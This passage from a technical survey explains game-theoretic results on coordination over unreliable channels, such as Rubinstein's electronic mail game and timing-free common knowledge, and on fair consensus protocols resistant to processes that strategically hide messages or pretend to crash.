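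"Approximate" means that a deviator can gain at most a small amount fixed in advance. A punishment strategy leaves every player worse off than in the equilibrium, even if up to k + t players do not take part in it.

Three players who rely on punishment can finish quickly on average, but no fixed limit on the number of rounds works for every game. Abraham and colleagues explain that with a limit, the punishment must become ineffective at some point. Ben-Porath's published three-player construction uses a fixed number of rounds, so it cannot be correct in general. It is still unknown whether punishment also lowers the number of players needed for sequential equilibrium, which requires the punishment to be credible.

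Asynchrony also creates new ways to deviate. Suppose a mediator tells everyone to play the number of the player whose message arrives first, and that player wins. Nobody controls the order of delivery, but a player who sends two messages may happen to benefit from it. Geffner and Halpern require an equilibrium to hold for every order of delivery, which forces each player's expected payoff to be the same whatever the order.

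All their main results are still restricted to rational probabilities, because players can send only finite messages. If players could send arbitrary real numbers, they could jointly draw a random number and use it to choose among rational equilibria. Wang objects that the players would then learn which equilibrium they are in, so their expected payoffs would change before they play. Wang proposes a scheme for at least five players that hides which equilibrium was chosen. Three players encrypt the recommendations, and two others draw and deliver them. The scheme also relies on random real numbers, and Wang claims only a Nash equilibrium for it.

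### Knowing who deviated

To punish a deviation, players must know who deviated. *Nash equilibria in games over graphs equipped with a communication mechanism* (Bouyer and Thomasset, 2019) studies games in which players move together from vertex to vertex of a graph forever. In each round, all players choose actions at the same time, and these actions jointly determine the next vertex. Everyone sees the vertex, but each player sees the actions and messages of only certain others, as specified by a separate communication graph.

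The example has five players, numbered 0 to 4. The intended play alternates between vertices v0 and v1 and gives players 2, 3 and 4 a payoff of 1 each. Any of these three can secretly divert the play from v1 to another vertex, v1′. If that happens every time, all three get 2. Players 0 and 1 always get 0, but together they can punish any one of the other three by sending the play to a final vertex where that player gets 0 and the other two get 2. If they punish the wrong player, the deviator gets 2 instead of 1.

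Suppose player 0 sees player 4, player 4 sees player 3, and player 1 sees player 0. Nobody sees player 2. When the play arrives at v1′, the players know that somebody has deviated, and they suspect the following players:

| Who deviated | Player 0 suspects | Player 1 suspects | Player 4 suspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| player 2 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 2 |
| player 3 | 2 or 3 | 2, 3 or 4 | 3 |
| player 4 | 4 | 2, 3 or 4 | 4 |

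Anyone who saw the deviation now broadcasts the deviator's name, and those who receive the name pass it on. One round later, player 0 has either heard from player 4 that player 3 deviated or received no name and concluded that it was player 2. Player 1 learns who deviated a round after that. Players 0 and 1 can then punish the right player, so the intended play is the outcome of a Nash equilibrium. Player 4 cannot escape punishment by blaming player 3, because player 0 sees what player 4 does.

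In another communication graph, player 0 still sees player 4, but only players 2 and 3 can find out which of them deviated. Players 0 and 1 would have to guess, and either player 2 or player 3 could profit by deviating, so no Nash equilibrium has this outcome.

These conclusions assume that at most one player deviates. The system contains only the intended run and the runs with a single deviator, so after a deviation the players can reason from what they know, without probabilities. If players 2 and 4 deviated together, player 0 would wrongly conclude that player 4 was the only deviator.

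Bouyer and Thomasset prove that if some Nash equilibrium gives the players the payoffs p, so does one in which they send no messages until the play visibly leaves its intended course, and then only pass on the deviator's name. More elaborate messages therefore make no other equilibrium payoffs possible. Payoffs depend only on the vertices visited, so the players can ignore a deviation that leaves those vertices unchanged. After a visible deviation, they need to know only who deviated, and no method spreads the name faster than passing it on at once.

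They then reduce the search for Nash equilibria to a game between two players, Eve and Adam. Eve proposes an action for every player. Adam either accepts the resulting vertex or moves to another that a single deviation could have reached. After such a move, the state of the game lists the possible deviators and, for each of them, who would have received that player's name and whom every other player would suspect. Eve now proposes a set of actions for each possible deviator, but she must give a player the same action in any two cases that the player cannot tell apart, which is the rule that a protocol is a function of local states. In the table, player 0 must do the same whether player 2 or player 3 deviated.

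Eve wins for payoffs p if the play in which Adam always accepts gives p, and in every other play no remaining suspect gets more than their payoff in p. A Nash equilibrium with payoffs p exists if and only if Eve has a winning strategy for p. The two-player game can be exponentially larger than the original, but its size stays polynomial if every action is always available and the number of players grows only logarithmically with the size of the original game's description.

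The theorem is about Nash equilibrium, so it does not require that the punishers want to punish. Players 0 and 1 get 0 whatever they do, so they lose nothing by punishing, but in other games a punishment that lowers the punishers' own payoffs would also satisfy the theorem's conditions.

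## Coordination games over unreliable channels

Halpern and Moses proved that no protocol can guarantee that two generals attack together if messages can get lost. In a game, a general may still accept some risk of attacking alone if attacking together is worth enough. How much risk he accepts depends on the payoffs and on how likely he thinks the other is to attack.

In 1989, Ariel Rubinstein added payoffs and probabilities to the coordinated attack problem to create the electronic mail game. Its players never take the risky action, however many messages arrive.

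### The electronic mail game

Ann and Bob each choose between a safe and a risky action. As before, v is 0 or 1 and only Ann sees it. The probability p that v = 1 is less than 1/2. Takamiya and Tanaka (2006), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality in the electronic mail game*, give Rubinstein's payoffs as follows, where w is positive and ℓ is greater than w:

| | Both play safe | One risks alone | Both risk |
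|---|---|---|---|
| v = 0 | each gets w | −ℓ for the one who risks, 0 for the other | each gets 0 |
| v = 1 | each gets 0 | −ℓ for the one who risks, 0 for the other | each gets w |

If v = 1, Ann's computer sends a message to Bob's. Each computer then automatically answers every message it receives, until one gets lost. Each message gets lost with probability ε, independently of the others. When the exchange ends, each player sees how many messages their own computer sent and then chooses an action. This count is the player's local state, so a strategy assigns an action to each count.

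The possible outcomes start as follows:

| Ann's count, Bob's count | What happened | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | v = 0, nothing sent | 1 − p |
| 1, 0 | Ann's first message lost | pε |
| 1, 1 | Bob's first answer lost | pε(1 − ε) |
| 2, 1 | Ann's second message lost | pε(1 − ε)² |
| 2, 2 | Bob's second answer lost | pε(1 − ε)³ |

Bob cannot tell the first outcome from the second, Ann cannot tell the second from the third, and so on. The outcomes therefore form a line like the one from r1 to r4, but with no end. As before, each message that arrives adds one level of knowledge, so E³(v = 1) holds at (2, 2), where three messages have arrived.

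### Why the players never take the risk

When v = 0, the safe action is never worse for Ann than the risky one. Rubinstein proved that if she plays safe in that case, then in equilibrium both players play safe no matter how many messages are sent. The proof is by induction on the number of messages sent.

If Bob's count is 0, either v = 0 or Ann's first message got lost. The odds are 1 − p to pε, so v = 0 is more likely. If he risks, he loses ℓ when v = 0 and gains at most w otherwise. Since ℓ is greater than w, he expects to lose, so he plays safe.

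Now take a player whose count is at least 1. The computer's last message has had no answer, for one of two reasons. Either the message got lost, which has probability ε, or it arrived and the answer got lost, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. The probability that the message itself got lost is therefore

ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is more than one half. In that case, the other player is at a count where we have already shown that he or she plays safe. Risking then costs ℓ with a probability above one half and gains at most w with a probability below one half. The player expects to lose by risking and gets 0 by playing safe, so the player plays safe. By repeating this step, we can reach every count.

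Making the channel more reliable does not make risking worthwhile. Vanderschraaf and Sillari (2022) work through the argument in *Rubinstein's Proof* with w = 2 and ℓ = 4. A player who risks at a positive count then expects less than −1, however small ε is. If v = 1 were common knowledge, both players could risk in equilibrium and get 2 each. Rubinstein thought the result paradoxical. He found it hard to imagine that a player who saw the number 17 on her screen would not risk if ε were small and ℓ only slightly above w.

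The assumption about Ann is necessary because the original game has a second equilibrium, in which both players always risk. If Bob always risks, Ann gets 0 from either action when v = 0. *Observing Each Other's Observations in the Electronic Mail Game* (2015) points out that this equilibrium disappears if risking together when v = 0 gives a negative payoff. The uniqueness result also holds in a game with a continuum of players, according to *Interim correlated rationalizability in large games* (2025). If everyone who has observed no signal plays safe, everyone always plays safe in equilibrium.

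### When the exchange stops after one answer

In Ann and Bob's four runs, the exchange goes no further than Bob's acknowledgement. Suppose the payoffs are the same as in the electronic mail game, Bob risks if he has received the message, and Ann risks if she has received the acknowledgement.

- If Ann has the acknowledgement, she knows that Bob will risk, so she risks and gets w.
- If v = 1 and Ann has heard nothing, she gives probability 1/(2 − ε) to her message having been lost, so she plays safe for the same reason as before.
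- If Bob has the message, he gives probability 1 − ε to Ann receiving his acknowledgement. Risking gives him (1 − ε)w − εℓ on average, which is positive if ε < w/(w + ℓ).
- If Bob has no message, or if v = 0, the other player is certain to play safe, so playing safe is best.

The strategies are therefore an equilibrium whenever ε < w/(w + ℓ). With w = 1, ℓ = 2 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 1/3, and when v = 1 the outcomes are:

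| Run | Probability if v = 1 | Ann | Bob | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | 0.10 | safe | safe | 0 | 0 |
| r3 | 0.09 | safe | risks | 0 | −2 |
| r4 | 0.81 | risks | risks | 1 | 1 |

Ann gets 0.81 on average and Bob gets 0.63. A protocol that must guarantee joint action cannot allow r3, in which Bob risks alone. In the equilibrium, Ann need not match Bob in every run, so the argument that led from r4 back to r1 stops at r3.

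The only difference from Rubinstein's game is what Bob can conclude from silence. After he sends his acknowledgement, he hears nothing whether it arrives or not, so his probability that Ann has it stays at 0.9. In the endless exchange of Rubinstein's game, Ann's computer would have answered if the acknowledgement had arrived. Silence means that either his acknowledgement or her answer got lost, and his probability that Ann has the acknowledgement falls to 9/19, or about 0.47. He will risk only if his probability that she will risk too is at least ℓ/(w + ℓ), which is 2/3.

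We can express this with common q-belief, a weaker version of common knowledge that Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. A fact is common q-belief if everyone gives it probability at least q, everyone gives probability at least q to everyone doing so, and so on. In r4, Ann is certain of the run and Bob gives it probability 0.9, so v = 1 is common 0.9-belief.

In the endless exchange, v = 1 is never common q-belief when q is one half or more. Common q-belief would require a set of outcomes, all with v = 1, to which both players give probability at least q whenever one of those outcomes occurs. Any such set has an earliest outcome on the line, and one of the players cannot tell it from the outcome just before it, which is outside the set. That player gives the earlier outcome probability above one half, and so gives the set probability below q.

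More acknowledgements make joint action less likely. De Jaegher (2007), in *Efficient Communication in the Electronic Mail Game*, restates the result for an exchange that stops after a fixed number of messages. When v = 1, the players risk only if they have received every message they could. For ε = 0.1, the probability that both risk is 0.9 with one message, 0.81 with two, and about 0.17 with 17.

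A similar line can arise without lost messages. *Local Global Games and Network Common Learning* (Rospuskova, Tamuz and Zhang, 2026) studies an infinite network in which each player has one weak signal about the state and also sees the signals of everyone within distance r. A player gains from taking the risky action only if the state is favourable and all their neighbours take it too. When r is large, everyone is almost certain of the state.

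If the players stand in a line, however, each of a player's neighbours sees one signal that she does not. She cannot predict this signal, however large r is, and her uncertainty spreads from neighbour to neighbour. If players need a high enough probability to risk, everyone plays safe in equilibrium. On a two-dimensional grid, each neighbour sees many signals that the player does not, and she can predict their average. For large r, there are then equilibria in which the players almost always risk together when the state is favourable.

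### When players choose what to send

In Rubinstein's game, the players' computers reply to messages automatically. *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game* (Binmore and Samuelson, 2001) instead makes communication voluntary, and makes both sending messages and paying attention to them costly. This game has several Nash equilibria. In one, the players ignore all messages. In another, Ann sends a single message when v = 1, and the players coordinate if it arrives. Bob sends no acknowledgement in this equilibrium, so Ann learns nothing from his silence.

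There are also equilibria with long chains of confirmations, because each player expects the other to play safe if a confirmation is missing. De Jaegher argues that these equilibria depend on the model's restriction that a player can confirm a message only after receiving it.

Suppose an equilibrium requires four messages, sent alternately by Ann and Bob. Ann's first message gets lost, and she hears nothing. If she can still send her second message, Bob receives a confirmation of a message he never sent. To deter her, he would have to play safe but still send the last message, so that she takes the risky action alone. If he didn't reply, she would realise that he had noticed, and she would play safe too. But replying would only lower his payoff, so the threat isn't credible.

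Bob can also ask why Ann would pay to send such a message. She has no reason to if v = 0 or if she intends to play safe, so he should take it as a sign that she still wants to coordinate, and respond by risking. If he does, she did not need the earlier messages. De Jaegher shows that only the efficient equilibria, with at most one confirmation, survive standard refinements of Nash equilibrium.

Free choice makes coordination possible but does not ensure it, because the players can still ignore every message. In *Faulty Communication*, Morris (2002) finds that Rubinstein's conclusion still holds with more realistic timing and in larger groups whose members never all meet at once, but he says only that it "may be robust" to strategic decisions about communicating.

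In games with many players, each may need only a few of the available confirmations. De Jaegher's *Beneficial Long Communication in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* (2015) shows that, in that case, allowing more confirmations can make joint action more likely. Coles and Shorrer's *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* finds that players may be able to coordinate if the arrivals of different messages are sufficiently correlated. Rubinstein's proof relies on independent losses, which make a lost answer nearly as likely as a lost message.

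Noisy information can help players coordinate if they can change their minds. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (Kuhle, 2026) studies a game in which two players prepare an action, receive a noisy signal of what the other has prepared, and then either go ahead or call it off. If either calls it off, both prepare again, and the delay reduces their payoffs.

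Suppose both players get 4 if they cooperate and 2 if they play safe. A player who cooperates alone gets 1, and the other gets 3. The first player normally prepares the safe action but, in 1% of rounds, prepares cooperation by mistake and goes through with it. The second player can prepare cooperation in every round and go ahead only when the signal shows that the first has also prepared it. If the signals are almost perfect and each delay reduces payoffs by 0.01%, this strategy is worth about 3.96 to the second player, while playing safe is worth 2.01.

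Kuhle proves that with small mistakes of this kind, the probability of cooperation approaches 1 in every equilibrium as signals become precise and the payoff lost to delay becomes small. The result depends on each player being able to veto the outcome. If players can force the plans to go ahead without losing any payoff, the safe equilibrium returns. In the electronic mail game, a player who suspects that a message was lost cannot ask to start again.

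### Do the players know that they are rational?

In experiments with close relatives of the electronic mail game, many people choose the risky action after only a few messages. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, argues that this is reasonable and that the models assume too much common knowledge. He focuses on the assumption that the players' rationality is common knowledge.

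For the two generals, Lederman assumes that each attacks only if he believes the other is attacking, and that a general who attacks believes that he himself is attacking. If both conditions hold and are common belief, then whenever both generals attack, it is common belief that they do. This no longer follows if the first condition is believed only to some finite level. For example, each general might take seriously the possibility that the other is a fanatic who will attack regardless, or that the other suspects him of being one.

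Lederman then constructs an example for the electronic mail game with w = 1, ℓ = 2 and ε = 0.1, in which anyone who risks when v = 0 gets −2. There are two possible types of each player:

| Type | Belief about the other player | Lowest count at which this type risks |
|---|---|---|
| Reckless Ann | Bob is certainly bold | 1 |
| Careful Ann | Bob is bold with probability 0.6 | 2 |
| Bold Bob | Ann is reckless with probability 0.6 | 1 |
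| Careful Bob | Ann is certainly careful | 2 |

Only reckless Ann is irrational. At count 1, she gives probability 10/19 to Bob having received nothing, in which case he plays safe. She risks even though her expected payoff from doing so is (9 × 1 − 10 × 2)/19 = −11/19.

Bold Bob is rational. At count 1, he expects reckless Ann to risk whether or not his answer arrived, and careful Ann to risk only if it did. His expected payoff from risking is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−11/19) = 7/19, which is better than 0. By the same calculation, it is rational for careful Ann to risk at count 2. Careful Bob can then also risk at count 2, because he is certain that Ann has sent at least two messages.

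Careful Ann and careful Bob are both rational, and each is certain that the other is. But careful Ann thinks that Bob may be bold, and bold Bob thinks that Ann may be reckless. This doubt is enough for both of them to risk at (2, 2). Lederman points out that longer versions of the example work for any finite level of mutual certainty that the players are rational.

Takamiya and Tanaka had already proved a general condition of this kind, that rational players can coordinate on the risky action only if their mutual knowledge of the payoffs goes to a higher level than their mutual knowledge of their rationality. In the example, careful Ann and careful Bob have one level of mutual knowledge of rationality. At (1, 1), they also have one level for the payoffs, and both play safe. At (2, 2), they have three levels for the payoffs, and both play the risky action. The condition is not always sufficient,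 since at (2, 1) they have two levels for the payoffs but Bob plays safe.

The objection refutes the claim that rational people can never coordinate over an unreliable channel, but it is less clear whether it explains what people do. The beliefs in Lederman's example fit a common prior only if Ann is reckless with probability 9/19, which is a lot of irrationality to assume. Players can also rationally keep playing safe if they expect each other to do so. Giving up common knowledge of rationality therefore makes coordination possible but does not predict that it will happen.

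Lederman finds some support in level-k models, in which people reason only a few steps ahead. These models fit laboratory behaviour better than models with common knowledge of rationality, although he accepts that the data do not prove which assumption is wrong. *The E-Mail Game Revisited* (Dulleck, 2002) takes a related approach in which players skip some steps of the induction. The better outcome is then an equilibrium, and its expected payoffs change continuously with the loss probability.

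Common knowledge of rationality does not prevent coordination in the four-run game either, because both players choose best responses and the equilibrium survives if this is common knowledge. Any real exchange of messages must end, so a player who risks after two messages need not doubt anyone's rationality.

Lederman's objection does not affect the theorem about guarantees either. Halpern and Moses assume that in every run either both generals attack or neither does. Lederman thinks this is an unnatural starting point for a theory of rational action, but it is the usual kind of requirement in a protocol's specification.

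### Common knowledge without a common moment

Even if every message arrives, a small uncertainty about the delay can prevent a message's content from ever becoming common knowledge, because all the players would have to learn it at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024), in *Common Knowledge, Regained*, propose a definition of common knowledge that removes this requirement.

Suppose Ann sends Bob the message "yes", and it arrives one or two seconds later. Bob does not know when she sent it. Gonczarowski and Moses ask what Ann knows as she sends the message and what Bob knows as he receives it, rather than what both players know at one time.

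In general, they choose a local event ψ_i for each player i, which is an event that depends only on i's local state. They then define three operators, written here in a shortened form:

- K_i@ψ_i φ holds in a run if ψ_i occurs at some time in the run, and i knows φ whenever it does.
- E_@ φ holds in a run if K_i@ψ_i φ holds for every player i.
- C_@ φ holds in a run if E_@ φ, E_@ E_@ φ and all further repetitions hold.

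When C_@ φ holds, φ is common knowledge between Ann as ψ_A occurs and Bob as ψ_B occurs. C_@ φ holds or fails for a run as a whole, so the two events can be hours apart. In static settings, where knowledge does not change over time, the definition agrees with the traditional definition of common knowledge.

Gonczarowski and Moses prove an induction rule that avoids checking infinitely many levels. If φ implies E_@ φ, then φ implies C_@ φ. Because E_@ preserves implications, E_@ φ then implies E_@ E_@ φ. So φ implies E_@ E_@ φ, and the same argument extends to every further level.

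In the example, let φ be "Ann sends 'yes' at some time in this run". If φ is true, Ann knows it when she sends the message. The message is certain to arrive, and Bob knows φ when he receives it. So φ implies E_@ φ, and by the induction rule φ is common knowledge between Ann when she sends the message and Bob when he receives it, although neither knows the exact delay. The same holds for a note that a carrier pigeon delivers after seven to eight hours, provided pigeons always arrive.

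This depends on the sending and the receipt co-occurring, which means that in every run either both occur or neither does. Suppose φ is true in every run in which Ann sends her message. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that the two events always make φ common knowledge between the players if and only if the events co-occur. If the channel can lose the message, the events do not co-occur, because in some runs, such as r2, Ann sends it and Bob never receives it.

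The new notion therefore does not arise in the electronic mail game. Gonczarowski and Moses do not consider this a defect, because the players in that game do not behave as if they had common knowledge. They say that a related notion, Friedenberg and Halpern's action-stamped common belief, does hold there. It concerns only what each player believes if and when that player acts.

A definition of common knowledge that avoids the problem of timing might be too weak to be useful. To test the new definition, Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of Aumann's agreement theorem. If two players with a common prior have common knowledge, in the new sense, of the probabilities they assign to a fact that does not change over time, then these probabilities must be equal, even if the players assign them at different times.

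### Equilibria in coordinated-attack games

Gonczarowski and Moses use their definition to find the best equilibrium in a large family of games. A coordinated-attack game lasts for 100 periods, numbered 0 to 99. A number q is 1 if conditions are good enough for an attack and 0 otherwise. Each player has a private clock, which may start late. A player may observe q at some time or never. In each period, a player can send a message of any length and can start an attack, which is irreversible.

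An attack succeeds if q = 1, Ann starts by period 49 and Bob starts by period 99. Each player gets 1 if the attack succeeds, 0 if neither starts, and a negative payoff U if somebody starts and the attack fails. The players share a prior over q, the starting times of the clocks, the times at which they observe q, and the message delays. The prior can be any distribution, including one in which these variables depend on each other.

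The theorem assumes that U = −∞, so a player will not accept any probability of failure. Consider the following strategy. In every period, each player sends everything they have learnt. A player attacks as soon as there are local events ψ_A and ψ_B between which the following is common knowledge in the new sense, and the player's own event is occurring:

- q = 1;
- ψ_A occurs by period 49;
- ψ_B occurs by period 99.

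Gonczarowski and Moses prove that this is a Nash equilibrium and that no other has a higher total payoff. The attack never fails, and no other pair of strategies that avoids failure does better in any state of nature. So an equilibrium with a positive payoff exists if and only if the players can attain common knowledge of this kind.

The proof has three steps. First, if the facts are common knowledge between ψ_A and ψ_B in some run, then both events occur in time in that run and q = 1, so both players attack successfully.

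Second, take any other strategies under which no attack ever fails. We can assume that the players send everything, since this gives them at least as much information and need not change when anyone attacks. Let ψ_A be "Ann is starting an attack" and ψ_B be "Bob is starting an attack". These events co-occur, since otherwise one player would sometimes attack alone, and they occur only when q = 1 and in time. By the theorem on co-occurrence, these facts are common knowledge between the two events. The proposed strategy therefore also leads to an attack in every run where the other strategies do.

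Third, no player gains by deviating. A deviation that can lead to a failed attack has an expected payoff of −∞, and a deviation that never leads to one cannot increase the number of successful attacks.

In one example, Ann's clock starts at period 0 and she sees q immediately. Bob's clock starts at period 0 or 1 with equal probability, and he never observes q himself. If Bob's clock starts at 0, Ann's messages take 50 periods and Bob's take 51. If it starts at 1, Ann's take 51 and Bob's take 50. In both cases, when a message from Ann arrives, Bob's clock reads 50 periods later than Ann's did when she sent it. When a message from Bob arrives, Ann's clock reads 51 periods later than Bob's did when he sent it. Neither player therefore ever learns when Bob's clock started.

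By the traditional definition, q = 1 never becomes common knowledge. But in the best equilibrium, Ann tells Bob the value of q by period 48 and attacks by period 49 if it is 1, and Bob attacks when her message arrives. They succeed in every run in which q = 1. Ann has to attack before Bob has heard anything, which she can do because she knows he will hear in time.

Another example requires two messages, neither of which is a reply to the other. Bob may never be present. A message takes one period if a player sends it as soon as their clock starts, and 100 periods otherwise. In the best equilibrium, Ann sends q at once, and Bob, if he is present, sends "I'm alive!" at once. Ann attacks if q = 1 and she has heard from Bob, and Bob attacks if he has heard that q = 1. These two conditions occur together. The theorem describes the best equilibrium in the same way for both examples.

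The infinite penalty makes the equilibrium problem nearly the same as meeting the guarantee that Halpern and Moses require. If every message can get lost and Bob never observes q himself, he cannot attack when he hears nothing, so Ann cannot attack when she hears nothing back. The same reasoning rules out an attack however many messages arrive, so no equilibrium has a positive payoff. Gonczarowski and Moses state without proof that an analogous theorem holds for a finite penalty, with common q-belief relaxed in the same way. In the four-run game, where the penalty is 2, Ann and Bob both take the risky action with probability 0.81.

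The theorem is also limited to Nash equilibrium. Gonczarowski and Moses let players respond arbitrarily to messages that the strategies rule out, so the result doesn't determine what Bob should believe or do if Ann sends such a message.

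## Consensus among self-interested processes

In the coordination games, the players wanted to act together but were hindered by an imperfect channel, whereas in consensus the processes may want different decisions even when the channels are perfect. Each process prefers any common decision to none, so it has no incentive to disrupt the protocol, but it may be able to influence the decision by lying about what it has received.

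Bei, Chen and Zhang (2012), in *Distributed Consensus Resilient to Both Crash Failures and Strategic Manipulations*, give an example with three processes. Ann, Bob and Carol start with the values 1, 2 and 3, and each wants its own value to win. Under a standard protocol that tolerates two crashes, they send each other all the values they have seen in each of two rounds, then decide on the smallest. Suppose Bob receives Ann's 1 in the first round and leaves it out of his second message to Carol. If he hears nothing from Ann in the second round, and Carol's message does not mention the 1 either, he knows that Ann crashed before reaching Carol. Carol has seen only 2 and 3, so she decides 2, and so does Bob. In every other case he decides as the protocol requires. His manipulation never breaks consensus, and it sometimes makes his value win.

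The trick can lead to disagreement if Carol, who prefers 2 to 1, tries it too. Suppose Ann crashes in the second round, after her message has reached Bob but not Carol. Bob and Carol both have the 1 from the first round, and neither mentions it to the other. Bob has just heard from Ann, so he decides 1. Carol hasn't heard from Ann in the second round, so she concludes that Bob never heard from Ann, and decides 2. Her conclusion would be right in the system that contains only runs where Bob follows the protocol.

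### The consensus game

Halpern and Vilaça (2020) model consensus as a game in *Rational Consensus*. As in *Unbeatable Consensus*, n processes communicate in synchronous rounds, and up to f of them may crash, possibly after their messages have reached only some of the others. A process's local state is its history, which consists of its starting value, every message it has sent and received, and any decision it has made. This local state determines its information set.

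Besides the usual requirements of consensus, the protocol must be fair. If c of the processes that do not crash start with the value v, then the decision must be v with probability at least c/n. For simplicity, the only values are 0 and 1.

A process's payoff depends only on the decision, not on how many messages it sends. It gets β₀ if the processes agree on its own starting value, β₁ if they agree on the other value and β₂ if there is no consensus, with β₀ > β₁ > β₂. A process can also punish the others by deciding ⊥, a special value that rules out consensus and so leaves every process, itself included, with β₂.

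Before looking for an equilibrium, Halpern and Vilaça have to settle what a process may assume about crashes and the other processes' starting values. The most demanding option is to assume nothing. A protocol is then an equilibrium only if no process can gain by deviating in any scenario, where a scenario fixes all the starting values, which processes crash, when they crash, and which processes receive their last messages. Game theorists call this an ex post equilibrium, because no process would regret following the protocol even after learning the scenario.

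### Pretending that a message never came

Halpern and Vilaça prove that no fair consensus protocol is an equilibrium in this sense if even one process can crash.

Suppose Ann starts with 1, all the others start with 0, and nobody but Ann crashes. We can order the possible crash patterns by calling one smaller than another if Ann crashes in an earlier round, or if she crashes in the same round but reaches only some of the processes she reaches in the other.

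In the largest patterns, Ann crashes after everyone has decided, so her crash makes no difference, and by fairness the decision is 1 with positive probability. In the smallest patterns, she crashes before sending anything, so the others are in the same local states as if she had started with 0. If all the starting values were 0, they would have to decide 0, so they must decide 0 here too.

In between there is a minimal pattern F* in which the decision can still be 1. In every smaller pattern the decision is certain to be 0. In F*, Ann's last messages must reach somebody, say Bob, because otherwise F* would be either the smallest pattern of all or the same as the pattern in which she crashes one round earlier after reaching everyone.

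Suppose that in F* Bob behaves as if Ann's last message had not arrived. The other processes then receive the same messages they would receive if Ann had failed to reach him. That pattern is smaller than F*, so they decide 0 for certain, and Bob gains because he started with 0.

The argument relies twice on the other processes being unable to tell two runs apart. At the bottom of the order, they cannot tell that Ann started with 1. In F*, they cannot tell that Bob is lying, because Ann, the only process that could contradict him, has crashed. If she were still running, they would hear from her in the next round and detect the lie.

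A single selfish process like Bob can do this, although consensus protocols tolerate crashes and even arbitrary misbehaviour, because the processes still reach consensus and his deviation changes only the value on which they agree.

Bei and colleagues had already used the same pretence against deterministic protocols with three or more possible values. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting implies that for each crash pattern such a protocol must have a dictator, a process whose preferred value is always chosen. If the dictator crashes before sending anything, another process must take over. So if we delete the dictator's messages one at a time, the loss of some message must transfer the dictatorship, and that message's receiver can pretend not to have received it. Halpern and Vilaça point out that a randomised protocol can instead adopt the value of a randomly chosen process, but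 their theorem covers randomised protocols too.

### Pretending to crash

Bob gains by lying in F*, but he must decide before he knows that Ann has crashed, and if she has not, the others will catch him. Halpern and Vilaça therefore introduce a prior π over scenarios and require only that no process gains on average by deviating. The obvious protocol fails to meet even this requirement.

That protocol runs for f + 1 rounds. In the first, each process sends everyone its value and f + 1 random numbers, one for each possible number of missing processes. In later rounds, it forwards anything it has not already forwarded. At the end, the processes still running hold the same collection of values. If t processes are missing from the collection, the running processes add up the random numbers intended for that case, modulo n − t, and the sum determines whose value they decide on. A process that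 notices an inconsistency, such as two different messages attributed to the same sender, decides ⊥.

In an example with five processes and f = 3, Ann starts with 1, and Bob, Carol, Dan and Emma start with 0. Ann receives everyone's first message and then stops sending messages, as if she had crashed. This helps her if Bob crashed in the first round and his message reached only her. His value then drops out of the draw, but hers stays in because everyone received it in the first round, so her chance of winning rises from 1/5 to 1/4. Her only risk is that three of the others really crash, in which case the remaining process may detect four crashes, more than f, and decide ⊥.

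Let p be the probability that fewer than f processes crash and that one of them crashes in the first round after reaching only Ann. Let q be the probability that f of the others crash. Ann's expected gain from pretending is at least

(β₀ − β₁)(1/(n − 1) − 1/n) p − (β₀ − β₂) q.

If the payoffs β₀, β₁ and β₂ are 1, 0 and −1, the gain from pretending is 0.05p − 2q, which is positive if p is more than 40 times q.

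That ratio is easy to reach. Suppose each of the other four crashes independently with probability 0.01. Three of them crash in about 4 in a million runs, and at least one crashes in about 4% of runs. Pretending is worthwhile if as few as one in 250 of those crashes happens in the first round and reaches only Ann. Making the protocol tolerate more crashes makes the ratio even easier to reach, because q shrinks as f grows.

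Ann can do better still, because the random numbers arrive with the first messages and she can work out who would win if all five values stayed in the draw. If she would win, she carries on honestly. If not, she pretends to crash, which raises her chance of winning from 0 to 1/4 when only she has heard from Bob. She then needs p to be only 8 times q.

### The repaired protocol

Halpern and Vilaça change the rule about whose value counts, so that the draw includes only the survivors of the first round that seems clean, meaning one in which nobody seems to have crashed. In every round, each process sends the others a report on who seems to have crashed and when, and everyone uses these reports to work out which processes seem to have survived each round. As in simultaneous consensus, f + 1 rounds always include a clean one.

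In the example, Carol, Dan and Emma report that they heard nothing from Bob in the first round. Bob is therefore out of the draw whether or not Ann passes on his value, so she gains nothing by hiding it. If Ann pretends to crash in the second round, that round no longer seems clean, and she is out of the draw too.

The random numbers must also stay hidden until it is too late to exploit them. Each process therefore splits its numbers with secret sharing, as in the protocol that replaces a mediator, so that recovering a number takes two points on a random line. The processes exchange their points only in the last round.

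One reason for the bound f + 1 < n is that it guarantees at least two correct processes, whose points are enough to recover the numbers. The bound also means that if one process chooses its numbers dishonestly, another still chooses at random, which keeps the sum uniform.

A process that claims to have heard from Bob must repeat random numbers from his message, so that it can't just invent the report. In the later rounds, Bob sends each process the numbers he has just received from the others. If Ann tells Carol that Bob's message reached her, she has to quote the number Carol sent Bob one round earlier, which Carol can check. This replaces unforgeable signatures and needs no cryptographic assumption.

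If Ann invents a message, it passes the check only if she guesses the right number out of n. If she guesses wrong and the message reaches a correct process, that process decides ⊥. With five processes and the payoffs above, lying gives her an expected payoff of at most 1/5 × 1 − 4/5 × 1 = −0.6. Telling the truth gives her at least 1/5, since her own value is in the draw.

If every process follows this protocol and f + 1 < n, it solves fair consensus for any prior. Each survivor in the draw has the same chance of being chosen, at least 1/n.

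### Being the only one to notice

When only one process knows of a crash, it still has an incentive to keep quiet, because its silence can make an earlier round seem clean.

Suppose Ann and Bob start with 1 and the other three with 0, and Ann hears nothing from Bob in the first round. She knows that he has crashed. She does not know whether his message reached the others. If it did, she can pretend to crash in the second round without reporting his silence. Carol, Dan and Emma heard from all the others in the first round, so to them it seems clean, and the draw includes all five values. Her options give these probabilities that 1 wins:

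| | Ann follows the protocol | Ann pretends to crash |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ann missed Bob's message | 1/4 | 2/5 |
| Others missed it too and report this | 1/4 | 0 |

Her local state is the same in both rows. Even if she expects Bob to share her preference, she gains by pretending only if she gives the first row a probability above 5/8.

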